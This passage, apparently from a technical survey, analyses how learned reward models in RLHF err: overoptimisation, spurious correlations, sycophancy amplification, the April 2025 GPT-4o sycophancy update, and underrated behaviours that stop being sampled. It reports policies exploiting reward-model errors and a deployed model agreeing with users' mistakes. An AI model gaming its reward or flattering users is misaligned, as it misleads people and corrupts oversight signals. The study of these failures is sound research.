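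Reward models of the same type can have similar held-out accuracy and still disagree about which response is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each. At the largest size, three billion parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two reward models from different language models chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained using one of them as its reward. The preference labels led the reward models to score familiar pairs similarly, but chance differences in the language models' earlier training affected how they scored other responses.

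Reward models built on different base models can differ in systematic ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that those built on Llama initially favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as care for others. More preference labels shrank the gap. One pair of reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 labels, though their training method deliberately preserved features of the base model. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models tend to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models do. If a team built its policy and reward model on the same base model, this bias would be present from the start of the loop.

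### Overrated and underrated trajectories

Errors in unlabelled scores can go either way, and the loop treats the two directions very differently. The policy that maximises the objective J from the start of training has a known form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a response a probability of 1%, though the response is exactly as good as all the others. If the reward model overrates it by 0.35 points, its weight is multiplied by e^3.5, or about 33, and the new policy produces it 25% of the time. If the reward model underrates it by 0.35 points, the amount c lost from one label, its probability falls to 0.03%.

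In the next round, people label 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses. They see the overrated response about 500 times, and if they judge it correctly, the reward model gets plenty of evidence for lowering the response's score. They see the underrated response 0.6 times on average, so they are slightly more likely than not to miss it. If its score stays too low, the policy trained in that round will avoid it too. The loop can therefore correct overrated trajectories more easily than underrated ones, which the policy may never sample again.

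In offline training, no new labels arrive to correct an overrated trajectory, so it is sensible to make the reward model more pessimistic. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) does this by adding a term to the reward model's loss that penalises reward functions under which a policy could score very highly.

Generalisation can also raise the score of an underrated trajectory c that the policy doesn't sample. By the update formula, c's score rises whenever a labeller prefers a trajectory that resembles c to one that does not. A lookup table would keep the low score until c itself appeared in a labelled pair. But if c still resembles the long, repetitive answers that labellers keep rejecting, generalisation lowers its score again with each rejection.

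## Overrated behaviour that the policy seeks out

A reward model's errors may average to zero over the old policy's trajectories, but they rarely do over those a new policy learns to produce. Training favours trajectories with high scores, and a trajectory can score highly because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the reward model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The highest score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With 100 responses the figure is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. Similarly, auction winners tend to overpay because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

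If the responses also differ in quality, selection picks up some real improvement along with the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the proportions for independent, normally distributed quality and error:

real share of the apparent gain = Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

When the two variances both equal 1, half the apparent gain is real. The best of 100 responses appears to be 3.55 points above average but is really 1.77 points above. Selecting with error-free scores would have gained 2.51 points. Even with the errors, the true reward still rises with every increase in n.

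Rare, large errors in the reward model can make the true reward fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives ten extra points to one response in 1,000, and these responses are no better than the rest on average. Best-of-100 selection returns such a response about 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 selection about 63% of the time. The average true gain drops from about 1.6 to about 1.0, although the scores of the selected responses keep rising.

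### A slope towards the error

Reward models give similar trajectories similar scores, so an error usually covers a whole region of responses, and scores rise as responses get closer to that region. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses a little more likely at each step, which moves the policy towards the overrated region. If the errors on different responses were unrelated, the policy could find an overrated response only by happening to sample it.

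Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, even at lengths where extra words have stopped helping. In the table, a response of L hundred words has a true reward of 2L − L²/2. The reward model has fitted the straight line L + 0.5 to human-labelled responses of 50 to 150 words.

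| Length in words | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 150 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 4.50 |

Within the labelled range, the line is never wrong by more than 0.13 and ranks every pair correctly. It would score 100% on a held-out test of responses from the same policy.

The KL penalty determines how far the policy moves along the line. Suppose the reference policy's responses average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 25. The policy that maximises J then averages 100 + 6.25/β words. With β = 0.1, the average is about 163 words, and the average true reward rises from 1.47 to 1.90. With β = 0.03, the average is about 308 words, and the average true reward falls to 1.38, lower than before training. The right β depends on where the true reward peaks, which can't be learned from the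 labels.

### Missing data and overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers, and trained reward models with between three million and three billion parameters on its labels. As they optimised against the smaller reward models, the gold score, which served as the true reward, first rose and then fell.

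Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at earning high scores from the reward model, but those scores no longer track what people want.

Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

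best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results correctly up to n = 60,000.

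"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the fall in gold score to the policy leaving the reward model's training data. Its experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, though the paper warns that this result may depend on its settings.

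These experiments used GPT-3 models and did not produce a clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that with M labels and a KL divergence of at most K, the true reward can rise by no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of that many random draws improves very slowly as M grows. If p = 1, going from 1,000 labels to a million raises this limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests how far to train. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further divergence cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

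They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 labels. For each reward model, they found the n at which best-of-n selection gave the highest true reward. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. Plain log M also explained 99%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

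The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label gives no information about responses outside its pair. Oddly, the theory still describes reward models that do generalise. Generalisation may change the height of the curve more than its shape, but the experiments do not test this. All the labels compared responses from one fixed policy, so the rule describes a single round.

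### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

The reward model and the policy are trained together in the loop, and the policy may never visit the regions where the reward model's scores are most wrong, but a new policy trained on the finished reward model might. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran the usual loop with simulated labels, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random starting parameters.

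The team's main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Every run used 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. They varied the policy's total training from one million to eight million steps, or about 20,000 to 160,000 per round. For each setting, they ran the loop ten times and trained five new policies on each finished reward model.

More training between labels produced better policies inside the loop but worse new policies, even though the number of labels stayed the same. In an example run with eight million steps, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, while in one with one million steps they ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model in the longer runs had fitted good running too closely and had few labels on the stages between poor and good movement. They did not test this directly. The new policies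 may have found overrated movements, or the scores may have given them no useful direction at the start.

A second task shows overrating more clearly. An agent moves around a 20 by 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the true reward favours staying in the inside room. The policies in the loop mostly stayed there, so the labels contained little information about the outside room. Some reward models gave cells in the outside room higher scores than any cell the policy regularly visited. When new policies were trained on a single reward model, some did much better than the policy from the loop, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no true reward.

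When the team averaged the scores of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the one from its loop. The policies inside the loop performed about the same with or without averaging, so testing only those policies would have missed the difference. Selection bias explains why averaging helps. If each of 200 unlabelled cells had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error would be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five independent reward models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2. Real reward models share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove those.

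Longer training between labels did not cause the same harm in a grid task, a room of 10 by 10 cells with a reward in one corner. New policies did slightly better than those from the loop and did not get significantly worse with more training. The learned reward did move further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC, which compares two reward functions and ignores changes that don't affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple for a gradual decline. The policy in the loop either found the best behaviour for the current reward model every time or explored so little that learning failed completely.

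The contrast between HalfCheetah and the grid tasks is consistent with generalisation between similar states causing the harm in HalfCheetah, but it doesn't isolate that cause. Although a lookup table would work in a grid, the reward models in the grid tasks were small neural networks. They received each cell as a separate label with no information about which cells were neighbours, but all the cells shared the network's later layers, so a comparison could still change the scores of cells outside it. HalfCheetah also differed in its difficulty, its learning algorithm and the way the new policies trained. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and vary only how the reward model generalises.

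Harder tasks provide similar evidence. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine Atari games with human demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference labels. They then froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new policy on it. The new policy never did significantly better than policies trained alongside the reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward climbed as its game score collapsed, which is strong evidence that it had found overrated behaviour.

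### Quality and a marker that always coincide

Overrating can also arise within the labelled data, when a good feature and an irrelevant one always appear together. Suppose every good response in the labels also has a neat summary at the end, and no bad response does. The reward model scores a response as

r = w₁ · quality + w₂ · summary,

where each feature is 0 or 1 and both weights start at zero. In every informative pair, the preferred response has both features and the other has neither. Each training step therefore raises the two weights equally. If training stops when good responses lead by three points, both weights are 1.5. Weights of 3 and 0 would fit the labels exactly as well, and so would 0 and 3. More labels of the same kind would not separate them.

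The equal split depends on how strongly each feature appears in the reward model's internal representation. If the summary is coded as 2 instead of 1, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight adds twice as much to the score. The summary then accounts for 2.4 of the three points, and quality for 0.6. A marker that is easy to detect can therefore get most of the credit.

On easy questions this may do little harm, because the policy can raise its score by giving good answers with summaries. On harder questions, it can raise its score by adding summaries to bad answers, so a summary stops being a sign of quality. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with a summary 0.01% of the time, a bad answer with a summary 5% of the time, and a bad answer without one otherwise. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the best policy for the learned reward gives a bad answer with a summary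 about 50% of the time and a good answer only 2% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when training makes a trait more common. Let g be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest. For the policy that maximises J,

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. The trait spreads if responses that have it get a higher average value of e^(r/β). The formula does not depend on whether labellers cared about the trait or it merely accompanied something they liked. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that training amplified a bias that was correlated with quality in a policy's responses, even though the labellers did not favour the bias itself.

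Shapira and colleagues applied the idea to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, agreement got the higher average score. As n increased, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The researchers trace the problem to labellers who prefer agreement rather than to coincidence, but either cause leads the reward model to reward agreement.

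### When the marker becomes harmful

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for accidental correlations in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The reward models learned from 52,326 error-free comparisons and ranked held-out pairs well, but the policies trained with these models did badly.

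| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned score of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column gives the learned score of the policy trained on the learned reward, followed by that of the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward was worse but had the higher learned score in every task, so the problem was the reward model rather than the policy's training.

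In the feeding task, almost all the labelled trajectories approached the person from the front, so the spoon moved backwards as it got closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward. The policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the labelled trajectories, so even a small weight on speed produced a large score. In both cases, the labelled data contained a coincidental correlation and lacked the trajectories, behind the head or with fast spinning, that would have exposed the error.

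Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly in Reacher. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. A larger reward model did not reliably help either. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the labelled data (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the situations that the policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).

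A reward model can also rely on a marker without causing harm, provided the policy can't produce the marker without the quality. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on true rewards, not preferences, for a grid task where an agent had to move onto a goal square. The model learned to give reward whenever no goal square was visible, which in the training data happened only when the agent was standing on it. When the researchers edited the goal out of the picture, the model gave nearly full reward. Yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because the agent had no other way to hide the goal. If the grid had contained an object that removed the goal, the policy would have had a reason to go to that object instead.

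### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how this can happen in a widely used product. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks contain information about quality, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour responses that agree with the user. According to OpenAI, the update weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changes to the use of memory and newer data may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

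OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

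Early use made the problem clear within two days of the full release, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions before withdrawing the update. The account does not separate the effects of the individual changes, and the clicks may have reflected what many users liked in the moment. It is therefore better evidence that a biased signal is dangerous than that a reward model can generalise wrongly from correct labels.

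### Whether the next round corrects it

Iterative preference learning can correct its own overrating, because labellers see many examples of any behaviour that the policy has learned to favour. In Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that the policy persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze it. When they kept training it, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but new labels could correct the reward model once the behaviour became common.

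This works only if the labelled pairs reveal the error. If a share s of responses has a flaw, the chance that exactly one response in a pair has it is 2s(1 − s). This chance is highest when s is one half and falls towards zero as s approaches 0 or 1. In the earlier example, where invented references spread from 1% of responses to 15% and then 92%, the share of useful pairs would rise from 2% to 25% and then fall to 14%. After one more round without a correction, practically every response would have the flaw.

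From then on, both responses in every new pair contain invented references, and whatever two responses share cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. Labellers may dislike both, but choosing one cannot lower the score for inventing references. Some older labelled pairs may still be useful if the team has kept them. Otherwise, the team has to correct the score while the policy still produces responses both with and without invented references.

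Labels also need to separate the features that occurred together. In the summary example, when a good answer without a summary beats a bad answer with one, the reward model's weight on quality rises and its weight on the summary falls. When both answers have a summary and only one is good, only the weight on quality rises. If people like summaries for their own sake, or users reward agreement, another round can strengthen the reward model's preference for these features.

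Tien and colleagues tested whether labelling the policy's own trajectories stops it from seeking out overrated behaviour. Starting with their existing labels and reward model, they repeatedly took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the old ones, and trained the reward model and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had very low test error and the policy still performed poorly. The labels were correct, so labelling mistakes cannot be the reason. The old data may have outweighed the new, or each round of training may have been too short, but they did not investigate the cause. The experiment, which they call preliminary, shows that fresh labels can fail, but not how often.

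Correcting one error leaves others in place. If the largest of 100 independent errors averages 2.51 standard deviations, the second largest averages 2.15, and the policy can exploit that one next. Generalisation helps here because lowering the score of one spinning arm movement also lowers the scores of similar movements, whereas a lookup table would need a separate correction for each.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much repeated rounds might help. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d equally between k rounds then gives

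R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, βd log k, reduces the damage done when the policy moves away from the labelled data, but not the part of the reward model's error that behaves like random noise, which has been associated with α. The assumptions are generous, since they imply that four rounds can achieve four times the peak gain of one. In practice, Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank over four rounds but did not disappear.

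The correction can also come too late. A better reward model may score the overrated behaviour correctly, but a policy that now produces almost nothing else has few better trajectories to learn from. Going back to the starting policy avoids this problem but requires repeating earlier training. When Wolf and colleagues did not do this, their policies often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

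## Underrated behaviour that stops being sampled

Because the policy produces an underrated behaviour less and less, a score that is too low can persist even if every label is correct.

This problem is especially likely with difficult skills, because early attempts at them tend to be clumsy. Suppose a robot is learning to cross a room. It could shuffle slowly (A), try to run and fall (B1), or run steadily (B2), which is best. The policy's first labelled trajectories include only A and B1, and people rightly prefer A.

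After these labels, the reward model scores A at +2 and B1 at −2. In a lookup table, B2 keeps its starting score of 0. In a reward model that generalises, B2's score depends on K, the similarity measure in the update formula. If K is 1 between a behaviour and itself, 0.9 between the two kinds of running, and 0 between running and shuffling, B2 loses 0.9 points for every point B1 loses and ends at −1.8.

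Suppose also that the reference policy produces all three behaviours equally often and that β = 1. The best policy for the learned reward is then a softmax policy, which produces each behaviour in proportion to e^score.

| Reward model | B2's score | Share of trajectories that are B2 | Share if scores count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Generalises | −1.8 | 2.1% | 0.05% |

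Halving the KL penalty has the same effect as doubling every score. So does a second round that uses the last policy as the new reference and keeps the same scores, because each round multiplies the probabilities by e^score again. After a third such round, the policy with the generalising reward model would produce B2 about once in 89,000 trajectories. If people label 100 pairs from the policies in the last column, their chance of seeing B2 at least once is 97% with the lookup table and 10% with the generalising model.

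More labels comparing A with B1 change the scores little, because the reward model already gives A a 98% probability of winning. A label in which B2 beats A would change them much more, because the generalising model gives that result only a 2% probability. The correction would start quickly, but it depends on sampling B2, which the policy has almost stopped producing.

### When the first attempt goes well

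Now suppose the first attempt at running is ungainly but gets the robot across the room, and people prefer it to the shuffle. B1 scores +2 and A scores −2. The lookup table still gives B2 a score of 0, and the policy still produces B2 11.7% of the time. The generalising model gives B2 a score of +1.8, and its share rises to 45%. If scores count double, B2's share is 1.8% with the lookup table and 40% with the generalising model.

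If the first attempt at B1 is equally likely to go well or badly, generalisation raises the average share of B2 from 11.7% to 23%. But it also lengthens the average wait for the first B2, assuming the policy doesn't change in the meantime. With the lookup table, the policy needs 8.5 trajectories on average, whether B1 went well or badly. With generalisation, it needs about 2 after a good first attempt and 47 after a bad one, or 24 on average. When scores count double, the average wait is 56 trajectories with the lookup table and about 1,000 with generalisation. Generalisation helps by spreading credit from a success, but the long waits after a failure raise the average more than the short waits after a success lower it.

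### The hot stove effect

Organisation researchers have studied the same problem in people and firms. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. Learners repeat what has worked, so they are biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

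The bias arises because learners tend to avoid options they underrate but keep trying options they overrate, which corrects only the second mistake. In an example from Rich and Gureckis's *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), someone who hears one dull talk in a good lecture series may never go back, whereas someone who hears one excellent talk in a dull series keeps going and soon learns that the series is dull. According to Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias also appears when learners sample a disfavoured option less often without avoiding it entirely. This version fits preference learning better, because a softmax policy never gives a behaviour zero probability.

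Denrell and March also find that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias but makes learners stay longer with poor alternatives. A stronger KL penalty has a similar trade-off. In the running example, raising β to 2 increases the share of B2 under the generalising model from 2.1% to 11.6%, but it also increases the share of B1, the fall, from 1.8% to 10.5%.

### Learning traps from generalisation

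The lecture example depends on bad luck, since the first talk was unusually dull. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) show that generalisation can produce learning traps, which are false beliefs that persist despite extensive experience. These traps can form even when outcomes involve no luck.

Their game has 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differ in four features with two possible values each, such as spots or stripes. Bees with a particular combination of two features, perhaps spots and antennae, are dangerous, and all the others are friendly. Players who approach a friendly bee collect honey, while those who approach a dangerous one lose several times what the honey is worth. Players who avoid a bee gain and lose nothing, and they don't find out whether it was dangerous.

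A player stung by spotted bees with antennae may conclude that all spotted bees are dangerous. This rule is false, but it prevents every sting. It also stops the player from approaching the spotted bees without antennae, which would show that it is false. In the 2018 study, about 45% of players settled on a rule that used one feature and only about 20% learned the true rule, according to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*

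The 2015 experiment tested whether self-chosen feedback was the cause. Half of the 101 participants learned a bee's type only if they approached it, and the rest learned it either way. In a later test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the second group 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule better (83% against 74%), so their errors were systematic. The groups earned similar amounts, partly because a few people with full feedback kept approaching every bee. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, a replication record for the 2018 study, lists two successful replications. In one, the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

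Rich and Gureckis also simulated the game in 2015 with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model could learn to pay more attention to some features than others. It fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees, so a shortage of information can't explain the result.

Turning off attention learning removed the lasting bias, but the model then took longer to learn to avoid dangerous bees. With full feedback, the model did better with attention learning than without it. The same way of generalising therefore helped when feedback didn't depend on the model's choices and hurt when it did. In the update formula, a model that ignores antennae has a high K between spotted bees with antennae and spotted bees without, so one sting lowers both scores.

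Early experience strongly affects whether people fall into the trap. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, ran a three-feature version with about 75 people in each condition. By the final test, 5.3% of people with full feedback used a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% of those with self-chosen feedback. The latter share rose to 42.7% when the order of the first bees made the danger seem to depend on one feature. Another order showed every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, but 28.9% still used a one-feature rule, so good early examples did not reliably prevent the trap.

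In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, more practice did not help players who were already trapped. None of the 19 who played a second session alone found the true rule. Another 25 watched the choices of a computer partner that followed the true rule, without seeing the outcomes, and a third of them found it. Exploration can also help. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a learning-trap task and learned its true structure better.

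These experiments show that the mechanism occurs in human learning, but none of them trained a policy on preference labels, so they don't measure how strong it is in a reward-model loop. The closest counterpart to watching a partner would be labelling trajectories from other policies, as Nie and colleagues did when they included responses from a pool of other models.

### Bonuses for uncertain behaviour

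An optimistic method adds a bonus to the scores of behaviours with few informative labels, so the policy tries them until there are enough new labels to judge them. Akrour and colleagues used a simple version, a bonus for policies unlike earlier ones. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds one term to the DPO loss that discourages the policy from giving high probability to responses sampled from the reference policy. This leaves more probability for other responses.

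Theoretical work usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let d be the difference between the features of two trajectories. The uncertainty about which is better is then

u = √(dᵀ V⁻¹ d), where V = λI + the sum of d_i d_iᵀ over the labelled pairs.

Here λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty is small if earlier pairs differed in the same ways as the new one, and large otherwise.

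In the running example, take λ = 1 and suppose people have labelled many pairs of A against B1. With the lookup table, the uncertainty u about B2 against A is 1.22, and a bonus proportional to u has to close a gap of 2 points, so it must be 1.6 times u. With the generalising model, u is only 0.44 and the gap is 3.8 points, so the bonus must be 8.6 times u.

Generalisation thus makes the policy less likely to sample B2, because it lowers B2's score and shrinks its bonus. A behaviour with nothing in common with A or B1, such as rolling across the floor, still has an uncertainty of 1.22 and a score of 0. An optimistic policy would try rolling long before it tried running again.

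### Comparing policies that differ

Another approach is to draw the two trajectories in each pair from different policies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) recommends keeping both policies near the one the current reward model favours, but different enough from each other to produce informative comparisons. It describes a practical approximation from other researchers, which compares the best and worst of four responses as ranked by a small preference model.

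This kind of selection can use B2 only if the current policy produces it. In the running example, the chance that at least one of four trajectories is B2 is 39% with the lookup table and 8% with the generalising model. If scores count double, the chance with the generalising model falls to 0.2%. Asghari and colleagues label the pair of responses on which their reward models disagree most, but this method has the same limit because it chooses from the policy's own 16 responses.

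*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) introduces PbPO, a method that trains a separate policy to explore. Each round, or episode, has two steps.

1. An "enhancer" policy learns to produce trajectories that are as uncertain as possible, as measured by u, when compared with those of the reference policy. The reference is the main policy from the previous episode. A judge labels pairs with one trajectory from each.
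2. The main policy maximises its lead over the reference policy under the least favourable plausible reward model. A reward model is plausible if it explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one.

The enhancer ignores scores, so B2's score of −1.8 does not make the enhancer less likely to choose it. If the reference policy mostly shuffles and only the three behaviours exist, the enhancer will choose B2, because many labels have already established how B1 compares with A. The second step is cautious, so the main policy adopts B2 only when the labels support it.

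Jia proves that the total true reward lost over T episodes grows roughly as κd√T, where d is now the number of features and κ depends on the largest possible difference in reward. No algorithm can improve on the order of d√T. But κ can be large, and is at least 57 when the maximum difference is 4 points. The proof also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features the method already has.

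In the experiments, each method ran for 300 episodes, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. PbPO used 32 pairs per episode. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Online PPO | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Online DPO | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| PbPO, one score per response | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, a score for each token | 57.6% | 72.4% |

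Exploration accounts for only part of PbPO's lead. Removing the enhancer lowered the final accuracy of LLaMA2-7B, but replacing the cautious second step with ordinary reward-model training lowered it more. The second step mainly protects against overrated behaviour. The tests measure only whether answers are correct, so they don't show whether the enhancer recovered behaviour that the reward model had underrated.

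### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Recent proofs suggest that preference learning may not need special exploration. In this literature, greedy sampling means training the policy on the reward model's current scores, with the KL penalty but no exploration bonus. The policy still chooses at random among many responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, under greedy sampling, the policy's total shortfall on the KL-penalised objective grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Optimistic methods achieve the same order of growth but need much more computation.

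The proof relies on the KL penalty, which stops any response from disappearing. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward model satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The scores in the running example span four points, so with β = 1 the ratio is at least e^(−4), and B2's share is at least 0.6%. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse also draws one response in every pair from the reference policy. Since that policy runs steadily a third of the time in the example, labellers would see plenty of B2 however the reward model scored it.

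The guarantee contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, the factor has 435 digits, so the guarantee isn't useful for a loop with such a weak penalty. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only a slightly larger total shortfall than optimistic methods.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves a stronger result for an easier goal. It counts only the true reward lost by picking the response that the reward model ranks highest, and the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. In its simulation, the reference policy chose each of six responses with equal probability, and the loss per round was close to zero well before round 100. Exploration is easy in this case because the policy keeps producing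 all six responses.

### What the greedy proofs assume

Both proofs assume that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. A bee player who considers only one-feature rules breaks this assumption, and so does a reward model whose features can't distinguish a fall from a steady run. The second proof also assumes that, under every reward function the model can represent, the best response to each prompt scores above the others by at least a fixed margin.

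They also keep the reference policy fixed. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the lower limits multiply. After four rounds with β = 1 and scores spanning four points, B2 can become up to nearly nine million times rarer than at the start. Direct preference training can lose variety in a similar way.

Finally, the starting policy must cover the good behaviour. For a fixed set of labels, the guarantee from Wu and colleagues depends on the largest ratio between how often the reference policy would produce a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In the running example this ratio is infinite, because the reference policy produces B2 but the labels do not include it. Collecting new labels each round solves that problem when the reference policy runs steadily a third of the time. If it runs steadily only once in a million trajectories, B2 still counts as covered in the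 online proofs, but people would label about a million reference trajectories on average before seeing it. KL-penalised training only reweights behaviour that the reference policy can already produce, so in that case a team would do better to add demonstrations or trajectories from another policy.

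## New labels that disturb old scores

A behaviour that the policy has stopped producing gets no new labels. It may still have old ones, but they do not guarantee that its score stays right, because fitting new labels can change the scores of trajectories that people labelled in earlier rounds. This effect is called interference. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses the term for generalisation that goes too far, when an update for one situation changes a network's output for others so much that learning becomes unstable.

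The update formula for an unlabelled trajectory also applies to one with old labels. When a new label shifts that trajectory's score, the old labels pull it back if they are still in the training data. The shift remains if the team has dropped the old labels or if the reward model is too simple to fit both the old and new labels.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Response length gives a simple example. Let L be the length in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be 3L − L²/2, which peaks at 300 words. The reward model scores a response as w × L. The policy's initial responses average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 25 words.

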